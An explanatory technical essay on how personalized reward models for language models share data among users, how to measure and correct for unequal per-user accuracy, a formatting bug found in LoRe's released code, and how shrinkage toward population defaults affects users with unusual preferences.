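# Unequal Personalization Quality Across Users: How to Measure It, Trace Its Causes and Judge the Allocation Behind It

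## How personalized reward models share data and parameters among users

Personalized AI systems adapt to the individual user. A chatbot might learn that one person likes short answers and another likes formal ones. Users who give little feedback, write in a minority dialect or hold uncommon preferences tend to end up with a less accurate model of what they want, and with responses that suit the majority instead. This inequality can enter at several points, and an important one is the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that is higher for responses people like better. Developers use this number to train a large language model (the kind of model behind chatbots), a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or to pick the best of several candidate answers.

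Suppose Anna and Ben both ask a chatbot how vaccines work. Anna wants the immunology in detail, while Ben wants three sentences. A reward model that has no information about who is asking must give each answer the same score for both users, so whichever answer scores higher, the system will serve one of them badly.

In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) imagine a population in which 51% prefer one response and 49% the other. Always giving the more popular response leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, while giving each response in proportion to its popularity leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. Only a system that takes into account who is asking can do better, and it could in principle please everyone if each user always prefers the same response.

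### The Bradley-Terry model

The raw material for nearly all of this work is the comparison: one piece of feedback in which a user marks one of two responses to a prompt as better. The standard way to get from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(y) is the reward of response y, then

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If two responses have rewards of 2 and 1, the difference is 1 and the model predicts that the user will choose the first response 73% of the time. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible.

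Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* that a comparison depends only on the difference between two rewards, so rewards of 100 and 50 fit it exactly as well as rewards of 50 and 0. They also found that rewards learned for different users can have very different scales. Adding or comparing rewards across users therefore requires rescaling them first.

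The formula allows for noise, since a user with a mild preference will sometimes pick the other response, but it cannot represent two users who firmly disagree. It treats their choices as if one wavering person had made them. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) proved in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* that if a single reward model is flexible enough to fit its data, its predicted probability for a pair of responses equals the share of annotators who chose the first one. Suppose seven users in ten always prefer the long vaccine answer and three always prefer the short one. The fitted probability of preferring the long answer is 0.7, which corresponds to a reward difference of ln(7/3), or about 0.85. That prediction is off by 0.3 for the seven and by 0.7 for the three, and a system that serves the higher-scoring response gives the three the long answer every time.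 Li and colleagues also showed that the error for the minority grows as the majority gets larger.

### What users share in each design

A personalized reward model scores a response by how much a particular user would like it, written rᵤ(x, y) for user u, prompt x and response y. Every design needs a population default, which is the prediction for a user with no data, and a user-specific part, which adjusts that prediction for each user. Designs differ in how large each part is and where its data come from.

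At one extreme, each user gets a separate reward model trained only on that user's comparisons. Users share only the pretrained language model from which every copy starts. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight personalization methods on three datasets and found separate models a strong baseline, which the best method with shared learning beat by at most 6%. The comparison probably favored separate models, since the datasets held between 53,000 and 333,000 samples for only five to eight users. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, consider it impractical for a service with millions of users to gather enough data for each person, or to store even a small set of extra weights per person. A new user gets no personalization, so the operator has to fall back on a generic model.

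P-RLHF, the design of Li and colleagues, shares almost everything. All users have one language model in common, and each has an embedding, a small block of numbers that the system places in front of the prompt as though it were a few extra words. In the basic version the embedding of user i is

eᵢ = e₀ + oᵢ,

where everyone shares e₀ and only oᵢ belongs to the user. Training uses each comparison twice, once with the user's own embedding and once with e₀ in its place, so that e₀ learns to stand in for a person without a name. (P-RLHF trains the language model directly on comparisons and leaves the reward implicit in the model's probabilities; Dong and colleagues use the same idea for an explicit reward model.) In another version each user's embedding is a weighted mix of a fixed number of common vectors.

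A new user gets e₀, and the model can also draw on any written self-description. Li and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on how neutral e₀ is, using ten annotators of Reddit summaries. They relabelled the data so that seven annotators always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. After training, the model wrote long summaries for the seven and nothing for the three, which is correct for someone who always prefers a shorter summary. With e₀ it wrote long summaries, much like a model without personalization. Li and colleagues count this as the desired behaviour, and it is hard to see what else the model could do without information about the user. But a newcomer who likes brevity therefore starts out with the majority's preferences.

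An embedding table has no row for someone who arrives after training. VPL (variational preference learning), by Poddar and colleagues, gets around this by computing the user's vector from a few comparisons. A network called the encoder takes those comparisons and returns a probability distribution over a hidden variable z. The reward model then scores a response given z. Training rewards accurate predictions of the user's choices and subtracts a penalty for the distance between the user's distribution and a prior distribution p(z):

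log P(the user's choices | z) − KL(distribution from the encoder ‖ p(z)).

The first term is an average over values of z from the encoder. The encoder and the reward model are trained on all users' data, and only the distribution over z is specific to each user. Before a user gives any feedback, that distribution is just the prior. The penalty also keeps the distribution close to the prior for users with little evidence, which is a form of shrinkage (pulling an estimate for one user towards the population default).

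In one test Poddar and colleagues simulated two users, one who chose the more helpful response and one who chose the more honest. VPL on a small language model predicted about 75% of their choices, against 50% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. They had filtered out the pairs on which the users agreed, so a coin-flip score is what one would expect from a model that cannot tell the two apart. The more worrying result came later. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that with sparse data and a very expressive reward model, VPL can come to ignore z altogether and revert to a single reward for everyone. Such a system still has a personal variable for each user on paper. (Feeding it another user's history and checking whether the predictions change would be one way to notice.)

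Group preference optimization (GPO) goes further and stores no user vector. In *Group Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) train a transformer, the type of neural network that underlies language models. Each training step picks a group at random and randomly splits its record into two parts. The network receives one part, including the preferences, and must predict the preferences in the other. Over many groups, it learns a general procedure for predicting preferences from a handful of examples, an approach called meta-learning. For a new user, the parameters stay fixed and the network takes the user's examples as input. The main experiments used survey answers from 22 demographic groups in the United States and from 14 countries, and a further test used individuals.

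The GPO network learns how preferences relate to one another only from the groups it is trained on. It is also not trained for the extreme case of cold start, the situation in which a new user has few or no comparisons. Because the network always receives at least one example during training, an operator needs to supply some other default for users with none.

The low-rank design is the easiest to analyse, because one line of algebra separates what is shared from what is personal. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, write the reward (in slightly different notation) as

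rᵤ(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V wᵤ.

Here e(x, y) is a list of D numbers that a pretrained model computes from the prompt and the response. The matrix V, with D rows and B columns, turns those numbers into B basis rewards, and wᵤ contains the user's B weights, which are non-negative and sum to one. "Low-rank" means that B is small. With D = 4,000 and B = 10, all users share a matrix of 40,000 entries, and each user has ten weights of their own.

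For the vaccine question, suppose B = 2 and V gives the long answer basis rewards of 2 and −1, and the short answer 0 and 1. Anna's weights are (0.9, 0.1), so the long answer scores 1.7 for her and the short one 0.1. From this difference of 1.6, the Bradley-Terry formula gives an 83% chance that she prefers the long answer. Ben's weights are (0.1, 0.9), so his scores are −0.7 and 0.9, and the chance is 17%. The same matrix V serves both of them, although they want opposite things. A third user might care only about whether the answer cites its sources. If neither basis reward depends on citations, no weights can represent this preference, however many comparisons the user provides. Because weights cannot be negative, a user who wants the reverse of what one basis function rewards can be represented only if V has another column that rewards the opposite.

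LoRe learns V and the weights of all existing users together, averaging each user's error over that user's own comparisons. For a new user, it freezes V and fits only the user's weights, wᵤ. If the new user has no comparisons, all weights fit equally well, so someone has to choose the initial ones. The average of the existing users' weights is an obvious choice.

Several groups combine features shared across users with weights specific to each user. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) infers a user's weights from only ten responses, and human judges preferred the resulting answers to the default ones of OpenAI's GPT-4o in 67% of cases. Barreto and colleagues also freeze the shared features and learn each user's weights. Their bound on the gap between training error and true error shrinks to zero as the number of raters grows,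 but not when that number is fixed, even if each rater provides infinitely many comparisons. For a fixed number of comparisons in the shared data, the bound is lowest when each comes from a different rater.

Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* that these methods estimate each user's weights in isolation and don't account for uncertainty in them. Their version represents each user as a probability distribution and sets the user's weights by how close that distribution is to a set of shared distributions. This uses patterns from the whole population to help estimate weights for users with few comparisons, but it also ties those users more closely to the patterns.

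Some assistants need no user-specific parameters because they keep a written memory of the user. Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, describe systems that store stated wishes, profile facts and past behaviour, and insert the relevant parts into the prompt. Dong and colleagues tested a variant that retrieves the three most similar comparisons from the user's history and adds those. Users of such a system share the language model itself, including whatever it learned in training about acting on a note like "prefers a casual tone". A new user's memory is empty, so they get the model's ordinary behaviour. Filling the memory takes some effort and self-knowledge, and Guan and colleagues note that stated preferences remain sparse because people are reluctant to give them, cannot put them into words or are unaware of having them.

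### The datasets and whether their users are real

Much of the evidence on personalized reward models comes from simulated users. PersonalLLM, by Zollo and colleagues, has 10,402 prompts with eight good responses each, and ten existing reward models score every response. Each simulated user is a random weighted mix of those ten scores. One setting controls how varied the users are, and at very low values each user is nearly a copy of one of the ten models. Low-rank designs assume exactly this kind of weighted mix, so PersonalLLM should be a relatively easy test for them.

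*Everyone Deserves A Reward* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced the domain-specific preference (DSP) dataset. ChatGPT answered 13,000 questions in the style of a practitioner in academia, business, entertainment, or literature and art, and an ordinary answer served as a fifth style. The original dataset has no individual users. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) created 500 users from it by assigning each one a favourite style. It gave 60% of users the academic style, 25% the business style and 5% each of the other three.

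P-SOUPS is also simulated. In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) instructed GPT-4 to judge responses by one of six preferences at a time. The preferences form three opposed pairs: elementary or expert, concise or thorough, and friendly or unfriendly. Li and colleagues and Dong and colleagues each treat the six preferences as six users. Because the pairs are opposites, some of these users disagree on practically every comparison, which is far more disagreement than a random sample of people would show.

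PRISM contains data from real users, which Li and colleagues describe as 8,011 conversations with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, along with the participants' backgrounds and stated preferences. That is fewer than six conversations per person, and Dong and colleagues judge it too small to model individual annotators well. Community Alignment, introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), also comes from human annotators. About 66% of its comparisons are in languages other than English, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can directly observe disagreement over the same prompt. The paper found that a model's usual outputs are too alike to reveal what people disagree about, so the dataset's candidate responses were deliberately sampled to be dissimilar.

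Simulated users are useful for an audit because they never contradict themselves, so careless answers cannot explain a low score for one of them. But the researchers set by hand how many users hold each preference and how sharply they differ, so the size of a gap between users in PersonalLLM or DSP is weak evidence of its size in a deployed product.

### Whether users still compete

Users may still compete when each has a personal reward. Anna's weights do not enter Ben's score, so the system can give each of them the answer they want. But when Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested P-RLHF, VPL and GPO on PersonalLLM and DSP, all three methods predicted less accurately for users whose preferences few others share. The researchers attribute this partly to training that adds up errors over everyone's comparisons, where common preferences supply more of the signal.

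## Measuring how well each user is served

An audit of a personalized reward model starts from comparisons that the developers held out of training. For each user, the auditor counts how often the model gives the higher score to the response the user chose. The measured inequality depends a good deal on what the auditor records for each user and how they summarize it. Most users also have so few comparisons that chance alone makes them look unequal.

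### Accuracy, gain and shortfall

The simplest measure is per-user accuracy, the share of a user's held-out comparisons that the model predicts correctly. Random guessing gives 0.5. An auditor can also record the gain, which is per-user accuracy minus the population default's accuracy on the same comparisons, and the shortfall, which is the best accuracy any model could reach for that user minus per-user accuracy.

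These measures can give different answers about who is better off. Suppose Anna has common tastes and answers consistently, while Ben has unusual tastes and often answers carelessly.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the population default | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| Accuracy of the personalized model | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Best achievable accuracy | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Gain | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Shortfall | 0.15 | 0.03 |

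Anna has the higher accuracy, but Ben has the larger gain and the smaller shortfall. Personalization has helped Ben a lot and Anna almost not at all, and it can do little more for Ben unless he starts answering more carefully. Accuracy is still the closest of the three measures to what users experience, since Ben's model is wrong about him about a third of the time, whatever the reason.

The measured gain from personalization depends on how the population default is obtained. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) studied a system that condenses six of a user's past news articles into a few vectors and feeds them to a language model, which then sorts a new article into one of 15 categories. Removing the history from the finished system lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, but the full system was only 2.3 points more accurate than a separate model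 that had never had any history. A model trained to use a history does badly without one, so removing the user-specific part tends to exaggerate its value. The fairer baseline is a model trained without user information.

The gain can also be negative. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that adding a user's profile to the input of existing reward models made them less accurate.

The shortfall is easy to compute for most simulated users, who never contradict themselves and so have a ceiling of 1. Real people are less consistent. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 participants from the PRISM dataset returned after two years to try four chatbots without knowing which was which. In the same sitting, they rated each chatbot out of 100 and ranked the four, but the highest-rated chatbot was ranked first only 68.8% of the time.

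A person's agreement with themselves is lower than the ceiling for a model, however. Say someone picks the response they lean towards with probability 0.8. Two independent answers to the same question then agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, but a model that always predicts the favoured response is right 80% of the time. If an auditor asks users some questions twice and finds an agreement rate A, the ceiling is roughly

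(1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2.

This comes out somewhat too high when some comparisons are harder than others, or when people remember their first answer.

### Summarizing across users

Suppose the model correctly predicts 85% of the choices of nine users in ten, and 50% of the choices of the rest. The average accuracy over users is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.815, which seems high even though the model does no better than chance for one user in ten. An average over comparisons can be even higher, because it weights users by how much data they have. If the well-served users have 40 held-out comparisons each and the others have 10, that average is 0.84.

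Zhao and colleagues, in the PAFO paper, add three measures of inequality. Write aᵤ for the accuracy of user u, N for the number of users, and μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation of the accuracies. The coefficient of variation is σ/μ. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, takes the average difference between two users and divides it by twice the mean:

Gini = Σᵤ Σᵥ |aᵤ − aᵥ| / (2N²μ).

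The third measure is the slope of a straight line fitted to accuracy against support rate (how widely a user's preferences are shared). On DSP, the support rate is the share of users with the same favourite style. On PersonalLLM, it's the share of other users who would make the same choice, averaged over the user's comparisons. Slopes from the two datasets therefore aren't comparable.

In the table below, the 90% have a support rate of 0.9 and the 10% have a support rate of 0.1. The last column shows what happens if the model gets worse until it is useless for everybody.

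| Summary | 90% at 0.85, 10% at 0.50 | Everyone at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over comparisons | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Average over users | 0.815 | 0.50 |
| Worst group | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.13 | 0 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.039 | 0 |
| Slope on support rate | 0.44 | 0 |

A model that has learned nothing gets a perfect score on all three inequality measures, which is why Zhao and colleagues insist on reading them together with accuracy. A Gini coefficient of 0.039 would be tiny for incomes, but it can't be read the same way for accuracy, because a model that has learned nothing still has an accuracy of 0.5 rather than zero. If we count only the accuracy above 0.5, the same users have a Gini coefficient of 0.10 and a coefficient of variation of 0.33. Both calculations are valid, but an auditor should say which one they are using and shouldn't judge whether the result is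 low by the standards economists use for incomes.

The coefficient of variation and the Gini coefficient also don't show who is at the bottom. The slope does if the problem is rare preferences, but it can miss gaps with other causes, such as differences in how much feedback people have given. The accuracy of the worst group is the easiest measure to explain to a non-specialist, but it only covers groups that somebody thought to define. If the 10% in the example are spread evenly over every age group and country, a breakdown by age and country will show no gap.

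### Sampling error

If a user's true accuracy is p and the test uses n comparisons, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.70 and n = 15, that is about 0.12. Even if every user's true accuracy is 0.70, about one user in eight will score 87% or more by chance and about one in eight will score 53% or less, so a histogram of the scores would look like strong evidence of unfairness.

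Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, worked out what this does to summaries of inequality. They were studying groups such as races and age bands, but the same algebra applies if each "group" is one user's set of comparisons. On average,

observed variance = real variance + average sampling variance.

The correction is to estimate the sampling variance for each user, average it, and subtract it from the observed variance. If the result is negative, the estimate is zero. Suppose the accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.15 across users who each have 15 comparisons. The observed variance is 0.0225 and the sampling variance is about 0.014, which leaves 0.0085. The real spread is the square root of that, or about 0.09. (To estimate the sampling variance from a user's measured accuracy a, use a(1 − a)/(n − 1). Dividing by n instead makes it slightly too small, which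 matters when n is 15.)

In their simulations, every other common summary was also too high, including the gap between the best and worst groups. The size of the error depends on the number of groups and how much data each has. Two models tested on different sets of users can therefore appear to differ in fairness when they don't.

Confidence intervals need their own correction. The usual method is the bootstrap, in which the auditor redraws each user's comparisons at random many times and recalculates the summary each time. Each redraw adds new sampling noise to the existing noise, so subtracting the sampling variance once isn't enough. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with 50 observations each and identical true performance. In 1,000 runs, none of the 95% intervals contained the true variance of zero, even with the single correction. When they subtracted nearly twice the sampling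 variance from each redraw's estimate, 99.7% of the intervals contained it.

Zhao and colleagues tested 100 simulated PersonalLLM users on 20 comparisons each. For P-RLHF, they report an average accuracy of 0.865 and a coefficient of variation of 0.146, which gives a standard deviation across users of 0.126. Sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.073. Subtracting its variance from the total leaves a real standard deviation of about 0.10. So roughly a third of the variance was noise, and the rest reflected real differences in accuracy between users.

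I would be much more suspicious of scores for "the worst 10% of users". Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, tested several personalized reward models on PRISM. Their own method averaged about 65% accuracy, but only 38% for the worst tenth of users, and they take scores like this as a sign that some users are hard to learn. But they picked the worst tenth by their test scores, which selects for bad luck. Their users had six conversations on average, with half of each user's data reserved for testing. If that came to ten test comparisons per user, and the true accuracy were 65% for every user, the worst tenth would still average about 37%. With 15 comparisons, it would be about 43%. One remedy is to pick the worst users with half of the test comparisons and score them on the other half.

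Romanova and colleagues had the same problem, because their roughly five test articles per user were too few to show who benefits. They measured how much each user benefited from having their own history instead of a stranger's. In their larger model, a tenth of the users accounted for 51% of the total effect, and the Gini coefficient was 0.76. The Gini coefficient was also 0.76 when they simulated users with no individual differences by redrawing each user's results from the common pool, so the concentration doesn't show that only a few users benefit. The standard deviation across users was slightly higher in the real data than in the redrawn data in all six runs, so there may be some real differences.

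That limitation also applies to the variance correction, which estimates how unequal the users are without identifying the underserved ones. To get one user's standard error down to 0.05, an auditor needs about 84 comparisons from that user. But 15 comparisons from each of a hundred users, 1,500 in total, give a standard error of about 0.01 for the group's average. Most audits will therefore provide some information about groups and the overall spread, but very little about any particular person.

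The slope on support rate is less vulnerable, because random error in accuracy makes a slope less precise without pushing it up. But error in the support rate flattens the line. The auditor has to estimate real users' support rates from limited data, so the measured slope will tend to understate the problem.

These formulas all assume that the comparisons are independent. If several come from one conversation, the model will tend to get them all right or all wrong, and the true sampling error will be larger than the formulas give. Resampling whole conversations gives a safer estimate of that error.

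I don't think anybody should measure differences between users by having a language model play each one, even though data is scarce. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant, based on that person's profile. The simulated participants put the four chatbots in nearly the right order overall, but that doesn't show they matched individuals. Even when GPT-4o could read a participant's actual conversations, it identified that person's favourite only 40% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. When it held the conversations itself, it gave first place to the first chatbot in the list 45% of the time and to the last one 7% of the time.

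### Testing each user with someone else's model

Per-user accuracy can be high even when the system has learned nothing about a user, if that user has ordinary tastes. To test whether personalization affects accuracy, an auditor can score each user's held-out comparisons with the user's own model, another user's model, and a model that everyone shares.

If personalization works, a user's own model should beat both the shared model and another user's model. Beating only the shared model isn't enough, because the personalized model might have more parameters or better training and do just as well with anyone's user-specific part. Beating only the other user's model isn't enough either, because that model may perform worse for this user than the shared one.

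The news experiment by Romanova and colleagues shows that comparing a user's own history only with a stranger's can be misleading. Replacing a user's history with a random other user's lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, but the user's own history improved accuracy by only 2.3 points over the model trained without history. Most of the drop came from the harm done by the wrong history, and much of that harm had to do with subject matter. A sports fan's history is a poor guide to the articles of someone who follows politics, even if the two are otherwise alike. When the researchers reduced each history to six category labels, with no text, swapping in a stranger's labels reproduced 86% of the original gap.

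They therefore tried fairer substitutes. The loss was 3.6 points with a similar user's history and 0.9 points with an artificial history assembled from other people's articles, matched for category and similar in content. *Less Is Personal* (2026) uses a related control, replacing individual records in a user's history with other people's records that have similar content.

It also matters whether the users were included in training. In a separate experiment, Romanova and colleagues trained a model on half of the users and tested it on all of them. For users in the training half, using their own history instead of a similar user's improved results by 3.2 points. For the other users, the improvement was 0.65 points, with an interval from −1.1 to 2.2. The model may have partly learned to recognize the people it was trained on, which would not help new users.

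Datasets of comparisons can have the same problem with subject matter. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so swapping two participants' histories also changes the topics. An auditor can avoid this by comparing users only on prompts that many people judged, such as those in part of Community Alignment.

### Reward Basis Decomposition

The most direct use of this test on real preference data is by Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. Their model, RBD, keeps LoRe's shared matrix V but splits each user's weights into a common part w̄ and a personal part δᵤ:

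rᵤ(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V (w̄ + δᵤ).

Setting δᵤ to zero gives the population default. Unlike LoRe, RBD allows negative weights. It trains all the parts together on a pooled loss and penalizes large personal terms, which acts as shrinkage.

The Community Alignment experiment used 200 English-speaking users with a median of 225 comparisons each, which is a lot for this field. The PRISM experiment used 1,029 users with a median of 15 held-out comparisons each. Both experiments took the numbers describing each response from Skywork, an existing reward model that Eldagla and colleagues left unchanged.

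On Community Alignment, RBD predicted about 67% of held-out choices, 3 points more than Skywork on its own. But all the improvement came from the shared part. Including the personal terms changed accuracy by −0.0007, with a standard deviation of 0.0019 across runs. On both datasets, users' own models did no better than those of randomly chosen other users.

The personal terms made no difference at any of the nine shrinkage strengths Eldagla and colleagues tried, including no shrinkage, so overly strong shrinkage doesn't seem to explain the result. The terms also didn't help among the 141 users with at least 200 comparisons, or the 37 with at least 250.

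They also simulated new users by training the shared part on 140 people, freezing it, and fitting only the personal terms for the other 60. With five comparisons per new user, accuracy was 0.654, against 0.666 when everyone was left on the population default. This difference of −0.0124 has a standard deviation of 0.0129 over three runs, so it could easily be chance. The differences at 10, 25 and 50 comparisons were −0.0114, −0.0034 and −0.0053. There was no sign of a benefit at any of these four sizes, and some sign that fitting a person's tastes from five or ten answers does slight harm.

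A result of zero could mean that the method doesn't work, so Eldagla and colleagues checked whether it could find individual preferences they had planted. They created 60 artificial users with known and often opposite tastes, all judging the same pool of responses. A single shared model predicted 52% of these users' choices, and their own models predicted 91%. Averaged over four runs, a user's own model beat another user's by 40 points.

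The second check used the real PRISM responses. The researchers divided users into two groups, altered the numbers describing each response so that the groups had opposite preferences along one direction, and gave every user 15 comparisons. Accuracy was 54% without the planted preference and 83% with it. This rules out the simplest explanation for the PRISM result, that 15 comparisons are never enough.

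But the planted preference was very strong. The difference between two responses is a list of 4,096 numbers, and at the weakest setting reported, the planted preference was half the typical length of that whole difference. If that length were spread evenly over 4,096 directions, each would get about 1/64 of it, so the planted preference was roughly thirty times larger than the difference in an average direction. Real differences between people are presumably weaker and more complicated than two opposed camps. Eldagla and colleagues accept that their controls don't rule out weaker preferences or preferences that take a different form.

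Another reason for caution is that Skywork was trained to give one score for everyone, so it may have lost information about responses that matters only to some people. The experiments also covered only one underlying model and two datasets. An average gain of zero could also hide a benefit for a small minority. If 2% of users gained 10 points each and nobody else gained anything, the average would rise by 0.002, about the same as the variation between runs. This possibility is very important for an audit of minority users, and testing it would require splitting the results by support rate.

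### An error in LoRe's released code

While preparing their comparison, Eldagla and colleagues found a bug in the code that accompanies LoRe. It stored the chosen response as ordinary text but the rejected response as a list, so the model received the rejected one with stray brackets and quotation marks around it. A model could identify the rejected response from these marks alone. The held-out comparisons had the same flaw, so testing on them didn't expose it.

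After the correction, LoRe's held-out accuracy fell from about 0.98 to about 0.59, roughly what the underlying reward model achieves by itself. Eldagla and colleagues report that, according to private correspondence with LoRe's developers, the bug affected the accuracies in the original LoRe paper. The algebra of the low-rank design is unaffected, but those accuracies are not evidence that it works on real people. (The code also took its reference direction, towards which LoRe can pull its basis, from the wrong layer of the reward model.)

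On the corrected Community Alignment data, LoRe scored about 3 points below Skywork. LoRe got 99.5% of its training comparisons right but only 61% of the held-out ones, so it had mostly memorized the training data.

The three-way test would probably have caught the bug. Brackets mark the rejected response the same way for every user, so another user's model would also have scored close to 0.98. An accuracy that high should have been a warning anyway, given how often people disagree with themselves.

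### Real users for whom personalization helped

Some studies of real people do find a small benefit. Cai and colleagues represent each user as a weighted mix of two basis rewards and train the starting weights so that a few comparisons are enough to adapt them. Their best version reached 65.3% on PRISM, against 64.4% for a single shared model, and 69.6% against 67.8% on a set of Reddit summaries with 100 training comparisons per user. Part of that improvement comes from using a newer version of Skywork than the shared model used. With the same version, the gains shrink to 0.5 points on PRISM and 1.0 on Reddit. Most of the other personalized methods they tried, including LoRe, did no better than the shared model on PRISM. Cai and colleagues didn't test users with each other's weights, so some of the remaining gain may come from better shared training.

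The experiment by Kirk and colleagues is more persuasive because the people who had supplied the data judged the results. One of the four chatbots was a P-RLHF model with an embedding for each participant, and another was trained in the ordinary way on everyone's pooled PRISM comparisons. Participants rated the personalized chatbot 5.78 points out of 100 above the original, untuned model, and the pooled one 4.33 points above it. The 1.46-point difference between the two was statistically significant but small, and the difference in their rankings wasn't significant.

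About three quarters of the improvement came from training on other people's preferences. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may already personalize somewhat, because people ask about different things and it can learn what those who raise a given topic tend to like. The personalized chatbot also wrote longer answers than the untuned model, and participants preferred longer answers. When the researchers adjusted for length, the personalized chatbot kept a significant advantage over the untuned model on all of their main measures, while the pooled chatbot lost more of its advantage. This is some evidence that the embeddings contain more than a preference for long answers.

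I think current methods learn a little about real individuals, and in some set-ups nothing detectable. If so, differences in per-user accuracy on real data mostly reflect how well the shared model suits each person, and a low score is a sign of unusual tastes, inconsistent answers or bad luck in the test. Kirk and colleagues could investigate this fairly easily by giving each participant a chatbot that uses another participant's embedding and seeing how much of the 1.46 points disappears.

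## Users who have given little feedback

Most people give a personalized system very little to learn from, as PRISM illustrates. Recommender systems, which suggest products or films based on past behaviour, have much longer records and show a similar pattern. *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) counted customers' interactions in three sets of Amazon reviews. In the beauty products set, 70% of customers had at least five interactions in the training data, 15% at least ten, and 1.4% at least thirty.

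A system still has to make predictions for users who have given only two or three comparisons, and it bases them mostly on the population default. This works well for users with common tastes, but those with unusual tastes may have to give a lot of feedback before their predictions become accurate, and a short calculation shows how much.

### The shrinkage formula

Suppose an operator wants to estimate how much each user likes long answers. A comparison between a long and a short answer counts as +1 if the user picks the long one and −1 if the user picks the short one. The mean over all users is +0.8, which means that people pick the long answer 90% of the time. For a user with n comparisons, shrinkage combines the user's own mean with the population mean:

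estimate = (n × own mean + k × population mean) / (n + k).

The strength of the prior, k, works like a number of imaginary comparisons that every user starts with. If k = 20, each user starts with 18 imaginary choices of the long answer and 2 of the short one. Suppose Ben, who wants short answers, picks the short one five times. His totals are then 18 long and 7 short, so the estimate is (18 − 7)/25 = +0.44 and the system still gives him long answers.

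| Comparisons | Ben (always picks short) | Anna (always picks long) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.80 | +0.80 |
| 5 | +0.44 | +0.84 |
| 10 | +0.20 | +0.87 |
| 16 | 0 | +0.89 |
| 30 | −0.28 | +0.92 |
| 100 | −0.70 | +0.97 |

Ben's estimate starts with the wrong sign, reaches zero at 16 comparisons, and has the right sign only from the 17th. Anna gets the right answers before she has given any feedback, so the same shortage of data harms only Ben.

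The formula follows from a standard result that Bradley Efron derives in his textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*. Suppose users' true means vary around a population mean M with variance A, and one user's observed mean z has sampling variance σ₀². If both follow a normal distribution, the estimate with the lowest expected squared error is

M + B(z − M), where B = A / (A + σ₀²).

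If a single comparison has variance s², the mean of n comparisons has sampling variance s²/n. Substituting this gives B = n / (n + s²/A), which is the first formula with k = s²/A. So k should be larger when answers are noisier and users are more alike.

That makes k = 20 a strong assumption in this example, because it implies that users' true means have a standard deviation of only about 0.13. If the means follow a beta distribution, the usual choice for proportions, only about one user in 26,000 prefers short answers overall. In a different population, nine users in ten might always pick the long answer and the tenth always pick the short one. The mean would still be +0.8, but a single comparison would be enough to distinguish the two kinds of user, so the right k would be zero.

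An operator therefore can't choose k from the default alone. The operator can estimate A by taking users' means and applying the variance correction used earlier for per-user accuracy.

In models that shrink through a penalty, such as VPL and RBD, the penalty's strength replaces k. If the same strength is used for every kind of preference, one that suits answer length may be much too high for humour, on which users differ more.

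### Why shrinkage lowers the total error

The obvious alternative is to go by each user's own record, but short records are mostly noise. (With five comparisons per new user, RBD's personal terms did slightly worse than the default.)

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, illustrated the benefit of shrinkage with 18 baseball players. They used each player's batting average over his first 45 attempts of the 1970 season to predict his average for the rest of it. Pulling every player's early average towards the group mean cut the total squared error by a factor of 3.5 and improved the prediction for 15 of the 18.

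This was more than a lucky sample. Willard James and Charles Stein had proved in 1961 that for three or more quantities with normally distributed noise, shrinkage has a lower expected total squared error than separate averages, whatever the true values are. (It takes four or more if the group mean also comes from the data.)

Shrinkage matters most when people have very different amounts of data. Efron and Morris also studied toxoplasmosis infection rates in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest observed rate was 29% above expectation, with a standard error of 30 points, and shrinkage cut its estimate to 3.5%. The next city was 21% above expectation, with a standard error of 4 points, and its estimate fell only to 19%. An extreme record based on little data is usually a fluke, so on average it's right to discount it. Ben's five short answers look like such a record.

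The James-Stein theorem covers only the total error across all the quantities being estimated. Efron's chapter reports a simulation with ten quantities, nine with true values between −0.81 and 1.89 and one at 4. Shrinkage towards zero reduced the total error from 10.12 to 8.13. The error fell for each of the nine, and their combined error fell by a third, but the error for the tenth rose from 1.08 to 2.04. Efron describes statisticians' caution about this as protecting individuals from the "tyranny of the majority".

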